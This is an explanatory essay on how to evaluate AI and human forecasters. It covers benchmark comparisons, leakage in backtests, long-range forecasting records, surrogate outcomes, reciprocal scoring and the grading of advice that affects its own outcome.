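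Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published later in July, objects to the 2024 baseline for another reason. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. It also criticises the questions, noting that the one about Messi and Ronaldo counts as a market question but can be answered from a sports database, while its clients bring harder problems with less data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection to the conditions of the 2024 round is sound. The institute measured how superforecasters perform alone on a single day, which probably understates what they can do.

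Another feature of the comparison favours the humans. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd, since a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This objection applies less to systems such as Cassi's, which combine several models. Nobody knows how far the two distortions cancel out.

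The institute had already conceded much of this. In its July post, it listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat, warned that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. For autumn 2026, it announced a new round with superforecasters, updated dataset questions, and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a single probability. Good Judgment has already objected that another round like the last would only produce a new set of human forecasts that would also go out of date. It wants a contest in which both sides keep updating their forecasts and public and private decision-makers supply the questions.

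### Beating a price that everyone can see

For market questions on ForecastBench, entrants are given the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, as were the superforecasters. An AI system can therefore get a respectable score by repeating the price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. This makes copying hard to rule out but doesn't prove it, because two good forecasters with the same evidence will tend to agree.

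ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who only copied the market price would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three-quarters of the 273 entries in the table scored no better than the copier would have. The institute also runs its own simple models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the price.

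Dominus then tested each of 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the fact that, among so many entries, some will look good by chance. Without that correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better. Dominus thinks it is fair to read those two results uncorrected because other people had singled them out beforehand.

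The analysis overstates this result by presenting it as a failure to beat the price that entrants saw. The test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the price entrants saw. An entrant could therefore improve on the price it saw and still fail. The institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because entrants to the main table have tools and added software. A system that can search the web may well find a current price. The institute also plans to retire its separate table for simple models without such tools.

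Whether it matters that an AI forecaster copies the market depends on who uses the forecast. An investor who can already see the market price benefits only if the forecast improves on it. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but cited market trackers as its main evidence. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI dipped below 90% before rising back into line. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but a single meeting is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

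Later evidence comparing people with markets has a similar weakness. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat would win an undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters had given the Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket had in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan. The Democrats won all four races, but a single national swing could explain those results.

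### Asking about the past

Live tests are too slow for a developer who changes a system every week. A backtest avoids the wait by asking about past events as if they had not happened yet. The developer picks a date, say 1 March 2025, gives the system only what people knew then, and can score its forecasts the same day. The scores mean little if later information reaches the system. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this temporal leakage happens, some of them hard to notice.

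A system can also infer the answer to a backtest question without seeing a leaked document. Suppose a backtest in 2025 uses a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The answer is known because she died in 2022, but she would not have turned 100 until April 2026. A system that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that nobody could yet have confirmed a Yes, so the answer must be No, without knowing anything about her health. Conversely, if a question about whether something will happen before 2036 has already resolved, the answer is almost certainly Yes.

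Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a set published by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In another set, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for a system that knew when they had resolved. If a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.20 gets a perfect score of zero on 10% of the questions, its average falls to 0.18. That gain is twice the 0.01 gap that takes nearly 800 questions to detect. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using a question only if a grader could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers. The question about the Queen did not meet this condition in 2025 but has met it since the date of her hundredth birthday.

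Search results also leak later information. Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo let users restrict results by date, but publishers update pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments carry recent news. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them using later data. A search for "wuhan", limited to the period before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had reason to look up before the Covid-19 pandemic.

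A developer can filter out pages that plainly mention later events, but doing so also distorts the test. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reported that a merger was certain and later corrected the page. The filter removes the corrected page, so the system never sees the original report, which would have misled a forecaster at the time. The system then looks more skilful than it is.

A model may also remember the outcome from its training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model, mainly to warn users that it may be wrong about later events, but the date doesn't guarantee that the model knows nothing about them. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When they asked when the US and Chinese presidents met in 2023, it said it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November.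 They can't be sure that it remembered the meeting, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. A model's release date is a safer limit if nobody later adds news to its standing instructions. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a study cited by Metaculus, measured a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know.

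The choice of questions can reveal the answers even if the system has no access to later facts. Some researchers write their questions from news reports after the events. Newspapers report what happened much more often than what didn't, so a system can do well by favoring the answer that would have made the news. On yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues had written this way, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Paleka and colleagues estimate that such questions make up over 90% of the set, though they admit this is a subjective judgment. Writing questions from the news also leaves out some that people would have asked. If a company closes early in the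 year, reporters stop writing about it, so the set never includes a question about its revenue that autumn, for which the correct answer would be zero.

Old questions from forecasting platforms avoid some of these faults, but they often come with human forecasts. Users of Manifold, one of ForecastBench's sources, had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that has read those bets can match human accuracy by copying them, just as it can when its prompt includes the market price.

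Leakage is one reason to be suspicious of early claims that AI forecasts better than people. Metaculus reviewed several such claims that relied on backtests. In one, by Phan and colleagues, the AI's Brier score was 0.0934 on 177 old questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. The AI led only after a statistical correction that the researchers had not applied to the crowd; without it, the AI scored 0.0999. Another researcher tested the system on different questions and could not reproduce the result. The live results of 2026 support the claim that AI is nearly equal to the best human forecasters, but they don't show that the earlier claims were right when they were made.

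### Tracing and removing leaked facts

Recent work tries to measure leakage in each forecast instead of assuming that a date filter has dealt with it. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, start from the system's written reasoning. They split it into single factual claims and look up the earliest date on which the public could have known each one. A claim counts as leaked if that date falls after the backtest's date. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to see how much each claim moves the forecast, averaged over the orders in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is

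leakage rate = total effect of the leaked claims / total effect of all claims

where every effect counts as positive, whichever way it moves the forecast. If three claims move a forecast by 10, 6 and 4 percentage points and only the second is leaked, the rate is 6/20, or 30%. A leaked fact that made no difference adds nothing.

Three models forecast the answers to 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoff dates. In one condition, the model had only an instruction about the date. In another, it could also search the web with a date filter. In a third, software checked every claim, discarded any that dated from after the backtest date and searched again for replacements, and the final forecast used only claims that had passed.

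| Condition | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction about the date, no search | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Search with a date filter | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Search with a date filter and claim checks | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Giving the models a date-filtered search multiplied leakage by between 2.5 and 4.7, and checking the claims then cut it by 83% to 89%. To separate the effect of search from that of memory, Zhang and colleagues used another 827 questions, from ForecastBench, whose outcomes no model could have learned in training. Leakage on these questions was at most 0.6% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-filtered search, so nearly all of the leakage with search must have come from the pages that the models found.

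For Qwen, search improved the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.146, but adding the claim checks worsened it to 0.161. Nearly a third of the apparent benefit of searching disappeared, either because it had come from leaked facts or because the checks also discarded sound evidence. A low measured leakage rate does not prove that a backtest is free of leakage, because the method examines only the reasoning that a model writes down. A forecast would pass if the model used a memorized outcome to raise its probability but wrote a justification that contained no leaked facts.

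Paleka and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to keep an index of good-quality web pages for each period and let the forecaster search only the index for the period in question. Pages saved before the events happen can't contain later edits. A fixed collection also makes a forecast repeatable. A developer can run last month's system and this month's on the same question with the same pages, and attribute any difference to the systems and the randomness in their answers. On the live web, the results might also differ because the second run found a better article.

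Newer models learn about later events in training, so a frozen collection of pages from early 2025 is of little use for testing a model released in 2026, and the collector has to keep adding new questions and pages. Paleka and colleagues recommend using an older search tool, or a simple one that matches words without using information about their later importance, and accept that it may find worse material. If somebody assembles the pages only after the event, their choices can reveal what turned out to matter, just as a modern search engine's results can.

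### The questions that nobody tests

Live scores support the claim that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on public questions that resolve within weeks or months. These questions are far from a random sample of what people ask AI, because someone had to think each one worth writing and a named source had to be able to settle it soon. Many also have nearly certain answers by the time the forecaster sees them. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

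A person might ask an AI system whether their business partner will leave within a year, or whether their tenant will pay. No market or newspaper covers such questions, and the test results give reason to expect worse forecasts on them. Without the market price or access to news, the institute's simple models did little better than chance on market questions. Even a strong system, the AIA Forecaster, did much worse without search. Metaculus cites a live test in which its Brier score became 3.6 times as large. The business partner's own messages might make up for the missing news, but no public test measures how well AI systems use such evidence.

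Public questions can also be unfamiliar. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that both top human forecasters and AI systems have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance than a single 5% event happening.

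People deciding what to do often need a conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the next election. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters, and the institute is preparing a new test. Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead a voter, because a bad economy could both bring the party to power and cause the crash. To study whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. Alexander sees no obvious reason why the drop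 in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions should be different in the game than in the real world, although the real world is harder to forecast.

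## Outcomes that lie years away

### Three forecasts about the common cold

In July 2026 Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Some philanthropists had recently started a project to end the common cold and similar illnesses. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the probability at 7%. An AI forecaster from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question.

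This agreement makes it unlikely that any of the three numbers came from an isolated mistake, such as misreading the question. It is much weaker evidence that the true chance is about 8%. Developers usually build such forecasters on one of a few leading language models, which learned from much the same text, and the forecasters search the same web. If that text is too pessimistic about new vaccines, both systems will agree on a number that is too low. The human forecaster is more independent, but may well have read some of the same articles.

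Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters do well. That may be correct, but someone who merely disliked the answer could give the same reason, and there is too little data on how AI forecasters handle long-term or very unusual events to settle the matter.

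Waiting until 2040 would probably help a grader only a little. Infections are unlikely to halve whether the true chance is 7% or 20%. If they don't, a grader who initially thought the two figures equally likely should end up only 54% confident in the lower one. Telling them apart would take dozens of independent questions of this kind. The question may also prove impossible to resolve. FutureSearch's system pointed out that the United States does not routinely count colds across the population, and that the pandemic distorted the figures for the early 2020s.

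A grade in 2040 would also come too late to help anyone choose a system, since developers will probably have retired the models behind these forecasts long before then. The outcome might still be evidence about a method that later systems share, such as multiplying the chances of many necessary steps. Judging today how far to trust a 14-year forecast requires other evidence, such as the record of long-range forecasts that people made decades ago.

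### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

That record is poor. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and learned little from them. Many were too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at 232 million in 2000, but the two sources that later researchers found disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

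Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and few exercises compared their forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the current trend, which would have shown how hard the questions were. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the forecasts, so it is doubtful that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. When some methods did better than others, the studies were seldom designed to show why. It is also unclear how much the old questions resemble those a grantmaker faces now.

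One set of forecasts avoids several of these faults. In 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that they had collected in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully resolve until 2022 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. The researchers counted people as experts on a topic if they had worked on it professionally. By that definition, 15 were experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

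The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The forecasts in the "base rate" column have an unfair advantage because they use the actual frequency of change in each period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Topic and horizon | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
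| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts did better than the non-experts at every horizon. Over 25 years they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference to the forecasts about borders. Errors grew with time on both topics, about two and a half times as fast for borders. Even at 25 years, though, both groups beat the two simple rules.

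This is encouraging, but it rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' advantage depends heavily on those three. Tetlock and colleagues report that the chance of so large an advantage arising by luck is below one in a thousand. But their test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate observations, and Pakistan's tests in 1998 settled five of them at once. The evidence is therefore weaker than they report. They also chose slow-changing topics to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period that followed as placid. We shouldn't expect the same accuracy on, say, the price of oil or the next technology.

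A single outcome also doesn't show which forecasters were closer to the real risk. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. An AI system that calls a catastrophe very unlikely will likewise score very well every year until one happens.

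Without waiting for outcomes, graders can check whether an AI system's forecasts for different dates are consistent. If the risk of an event is constant and it has a 10% chance of happening within five years, it has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance over ten years and a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who began at 10% or higher raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this formula implies. A grader can look for the same pattern by asking an AI system for the chance of an event by 2030, 2035 and 2040. A departure from the formula isn't always a mistake, since some risks shrink with time, but it is certainly a mistake to give an event a higher chance by 2035 than by 2040.

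### Whether short-range skill carries over

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a partial test of whether short-range accuracy can show whose forecasts to trust for the next few decades. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about the next few years and about threats to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risks were all close to zero, so these results gave no reason to favour the views of either the more worried or the less worried participants.

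Short-range skill may still be useful for long-range forecasting despite this result. Nobody knows yet what will happen by 2100, so the institute could compare short-range accuracy only with long-range opinions. With just 38 questions, luck also makes the accuracy scores less reliable, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But the result does mean that the records so far can't settle the dispute between people who are worried about the century and people who aren't, perhaps partly because the early questions had little to do with it. If both sides expect the same things to happen by 2025, the outcomes can't show which side is right about 2100.

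The two groups' forecasts did differ on AI. Across four AI milestones, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%. For one of the four, AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The superforecasters did worse here despite their strong short-range records. Specialists were not reliably better, though. They were further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Their median forecast was $3.50, and the superforecasters' was $4.50.

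Individual superforecasters and specialists also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Such rules do well over three years because most things don't change much in that time. This makes it hard to certify a long-range forecaster quickly, as the 1988 and 1997 forecasts show. On nuclear weapons, a rule of always predicting no change was as accurate as the experts over five years, with a Brier score of 0.02 for each. Over 25 years the rule did worse, scoring 0.12 to the experts' 0.05. An AI system that has learned mainly to predict no change could likewise do well on the live tests and still forecast 2040 poorly.

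The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The institute can then check whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

### Predicting a late result from early ones

Graders who can't wait for the final result can look at an earlier one. A forecast that cold infections will halve by 2040 will look much less likely to come true if no cold vaccine has reached large trials by the mid-2030s. Medical researchers use surrogate outcomes, which are early measurements that stand in for later ones. A cancer trial, for example, may measure whether tumours shrink, because finding out how long patients live takes years.

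Usually there are several early measurements, and someone has to decide how much each one matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, let data from the past decide. Suppose a school system wants to know whether an AI tutor will raise the share of pupils who finish school, but has only just run a trial in which some pupils got the tutor and others didn't. The method then has three steps:

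1. Take older records of pupils whose test scores and eventual graduation are both known, and work out how well the scores predict graduation. These pupils need not have used the tutor.
2. Use that relationship to predict each trial pupil's chance of graduating from their early test scores. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the pupils without the tutor from the average for those with it. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

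In the simplest case, the calculation is a weighted sum. Suppose that in the older records the chance of graduating is higher by 0.5 percentage points for each extra point in maths and by 1 percentage point for each extra point in reading. If the tutor raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, the comparison within the trial must be fair, which random assignment ensures. Second, once a grader knows a pupil's scores and background, knowing whether the pupil had the tutor must not improve the prediction of graduation. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy. It would fail if the tutor raised test scores but also made pupils less able to study alone. Third, scores must predict graduation in the trial as they did in the older records, which the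 researchers call comparability. It would fail if a new exam system had since changed what the scores mean.

Athey and colleagues use clickbait to show how a surrogate can mislead. In records of informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. Clickbait gets many clicks without making people want the product, so an index based on clicks alone would predict too many sales. Adding the time people then spend on the website reduces the error, because people tricked by the advertisement tend to leave quickly. More measurements usually help, but they don't guarantee that surrogacy holds. The older records lack the treatment and the trial lacks the late outcome, so a researcher with only those two datasets cannot test whether the three assumptions hold together.

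Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where they already knew the answer. In the 1980s California ran a programme called GAIN to help people on welfare find jobs, and randomly chose who could take part. Over nine years, it raised the average employment rate in Riverside county by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate them from its early results, with data on people in three other places as the older records. The table compares the surrogate index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

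| Quarters of data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index was within 0.3 points of the true value, while the naive estimate was nearly twice the true value. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The naive estimate did not account for how much a job in the first year tends to matter later, which the older records showed. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of technology companies, describes a common shortcut called an autosurrogate, in which a company treats the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-run effect. Without a good conversion factor, an autosurrogate would also have overestimated the effect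 in Riverside.

The index could also mislead a grader. In the test, it gave about half of the true effect after two quarters, and only someone who already knew the nine-year result could tell that two quarters were too few and six were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched real long-term results, so that the next job programme could use the six-quarter index. No such library exists for most of the advice people now get from AI systems.

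Hidden differences between people can also make the index wrong, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method to deal with them. Suppose that in the older records, people who found work quickly were also unusually determined, and their determination kept them in work years later. A programme that pushes everyone into the first available job would raise early employment without making anyone more determined. The index would then predict a lasting benefit that doesn't occur. The index succeeded at Riverside, but it could have failed in this way, because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find.

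### Steadier hearts and more deaths

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), relying on the surrogate would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether a treatment helped at all. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to hope that they would also prevent deaths. Researchers first gave patients one of three drugs to see whether their extra beats subsided. They did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%), and the researchers then randomly assigned those patients to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo.

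The *Preliminary report* (1989) reports results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Deaths and cardiac arrests caused by abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were more than three times as common among patients taking the drugs. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

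All of these patients had passed the early test, because the researchers admitted only people whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. A grader who relied on that test would have given the drugs the top grade. Extra beats were linked to death, but that didn't mean that suppressing them would remove the danger. In Athey and colleagues' terms, surrogacy failed because the drugs also affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture. Collecting more data on heartbeats would have made the grader's estimate more precise without correcting this error.

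CAST exposed the error within a year because enough patients died in that time and the trial had a placebo group. An AI system's advice on diet or pensions may do its harm over decades. A surrogate may be the only evidence about such advice for a long time, and it is sensible to trust it more where earlier trials of similar advice followed people until the final outcome was known. Even then, a new kind of advice may affect people in ways that those trials never tested.

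### Paying forecasters to predict one another

For some questions there is no outcome to score and no useful early sign. One response is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will say and the organiser rewards them for coming close. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea through focal points, which are answers that people choose because they expect others to choose them too. Two teams that can't talk to each other need something to agree on, and if each expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

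In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method, in which forecasters predict each other's forecasts, on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that people who must predict each other still try to work out the truth, at least on questions that resolve soon. It doesn't show that they would be equally accurate on questions about 2040, where they may have much less relevant knowledge to agree on.

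Reciprocal scoring has a weakness when one person knows something that the others don't. Suppose a virologist has good private reasons to think that the chance of halving infections is 40%, and expects everyone else to say 7%. If the penalty is the squared difference from the others' answer, the virologist can expect a penalty of about 0.11 (0.33²) for saying 40% and none for saying 7%. The virologist therefore does best by saying 7%, which withholds information that would have improved the forecast.

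Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that deals with this problem by letting later forecasters learn from earlier ones. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the previous forecasts, and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability. If that is 5%, the market will have 20 forecasters on average. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone before them gets a payment for how much closer they brought the forecast to the final one:

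payment = *r* ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀))

Here *q* is the forecaster's probability, *q*₀ is the one just before it, and *r* is the final one. Suppose the virologist raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. If the virologist's evidence persuades the others and the market closes at 25%, the virologist earns about 0.085. If they ignore it and the market closes at 10%, the virologist loses about 0.037. Someone who just repeats the previous forecast gets nothing, so forecasters can't profit by agreeing to copy the first number.

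The formula is a version of the log score with the final forecast in place of the outcome, so forecasters do best by reporting what they expect the final forecast to be. If everyone else is honest, the last forecaster has seen all the earlier evidence plus some of their own. An honest forecaster should then expect the final forecast to equal their own, on average. Anyone who expects better-informed people to settle on 15% has no good reason to believe 10% now. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if they think the others are telling the truth.

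A forecaster might still exaggerate to pull the final forecast toward their own. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this becomes unprofitable once enough independent information arrives afterwards, because the later evidence outweighs one person's exaggeration. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too little information arrives after them.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. Real forecasters meet these conditions only roughly. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the few experiments on paying people according to each other's answers have had mixed results.

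Even if everyone is honest, the market can settle on a false answer, because its payments encourage people to report what they believe but nothing in it checks those beliefs against the facts. For example, five AI forecasters might all read the same mistaken article about a cold vaccine, and each might think it doubles the odds of success. The first one raises the forecast from 10% to 18%. If the others notice that they have read the same article, the forecast stays at 18%, which is still wrong. If they treat their readings as independent evidence, they double the odds four more times and the market closes at 78%. Every forecaster scored against that figure makes a profit.

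Systems from FutureSearch and Preseen would risk sharing errors, because they may use the same sources and even the same underlying model. People can share errors too. Under reciprocal scoring in 2022, a superforecaster who expected the others to give AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 would have scored best by saying 2%, even if they privately believed 30%.

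Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend such methods in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to scoring by real outcomes, but they say the gains may be modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead. High marks for agreement on the forecasts about colds in 2040 would mainly show that the forecasters can predict one another.

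## Advice that changes its own outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client can affect what happens. Advice is meant to violate this assumption. People ask whether to have an operation because they expect the answer to change what happens to them.

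### One patient, two possible results

Statisticians describe this situation with potential outcomes, which are the results a patient would have under each option. *Y*(1) is the patient's result with surgery, and *Y*(0) is the result with waiting. Each equals 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies. The effect of surgery on that patient is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but a grader sees only one of the two numbers.

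| | Would survive waiting | Would die waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive surgery | Surgery is unnecessary | Surgery saves the patient |
| Would die after surgery | Surgery kills the patient | Neither option helps |

A patient who survives surgery belongs in the top row, but nobody can tell in which cell, even if they know the exact survival rates. If 70% of such patients survive with surgery and 50% survive with waiting, the operation saves between 20% and 50% of all patients, depending on how many would survive either way. Between 29% and 71% of those who survive surgery would therefore have died if they had waited. Deaths are even harder to interpret, because anywhere from none to all of the patients who die after surgery would have survived by waiting.

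A grader therefore can't judge a piece of advice by one good or bad result. With many patients, the grader can estimate the average effect, which is 20 percentage points here, but only by comparing the right people.

### Good advice that looks harmful

Suppose an AI system advises 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones. It sends each severe patient to surgery with a probability of 90% and each mild patient with a probability of 10%, and everyone does as it recommends. On average, the results look like this:

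| Patients | Sent to surgery | Survive surgery | Told to wait | Survive waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 90 | 63 (70%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| 100 mild | 10 | 9.5 (95%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 72.5 (72.5%) | 100 | 86 (86%) |

Surgery improves the chance of survival for both severe and mild patients. Yet the bottom row makes surgery look harmful, because the system sent most of the severe patients to surgery and most of the mild ones home. A hospital that read only the bottom row might stop following good advice.

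Inverse probability weighting corrects the comparison. The grader divides each patient's result by the probability that such a patient would get the option they got. Among the ten severe patients who waited, five survived, and dividing by 0.1 makes them stand for the 50 who would have survived if all 100 had waited. The estimates for all 200 patients are

survival if everyone had surgery = (63/0.9 + 9.5/0.1) / 200 = (70 + 95) / 200 = 82.5%

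survival if everyone waited = (5/0.1 + 81/0.9) / 200 = (50 + 90) / 200 = 70%

Graders can use the same records to evaluate advice that nobody has followed yet. Under the system's advice, 79.25% of patients survived. Under a rival system that recommended surgery for every severe patient and no mild one, 80% would have survived. Operating on everyone gives the highest survival rate, but it means 100 operations on mild patients to prevent five deaths among them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on pain and cost, which these figures leave out.

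The method works only if every kind of patient has some chance of getting each option and the grader knows that chance. If the system had sent all the severe patients to surgery, the records would contain no severe patients who waited, and weighting could not make up for their absence. Very small chances are nearly as bad, because the few patients who get the unlikely option are weighted so heavily. One more death among the ten mild patients who had surgery would lower the estimate for surgery by five percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for one more death among the severe patients who had it.

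An AI system can record the probability with which it chose each recommendation, but a human adviser rarely can. When nobody recorded the probabilities, a grader can estimate them from past cases, but only if the files contain everything that influenced both the choice and the result. Suppose surgeons tend not to operate on frail patients and don't record who is frail. The patients who waited will be frailer on average and would have done worse with or without surgery, so surgery will look better than it is, even after weighting.

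### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

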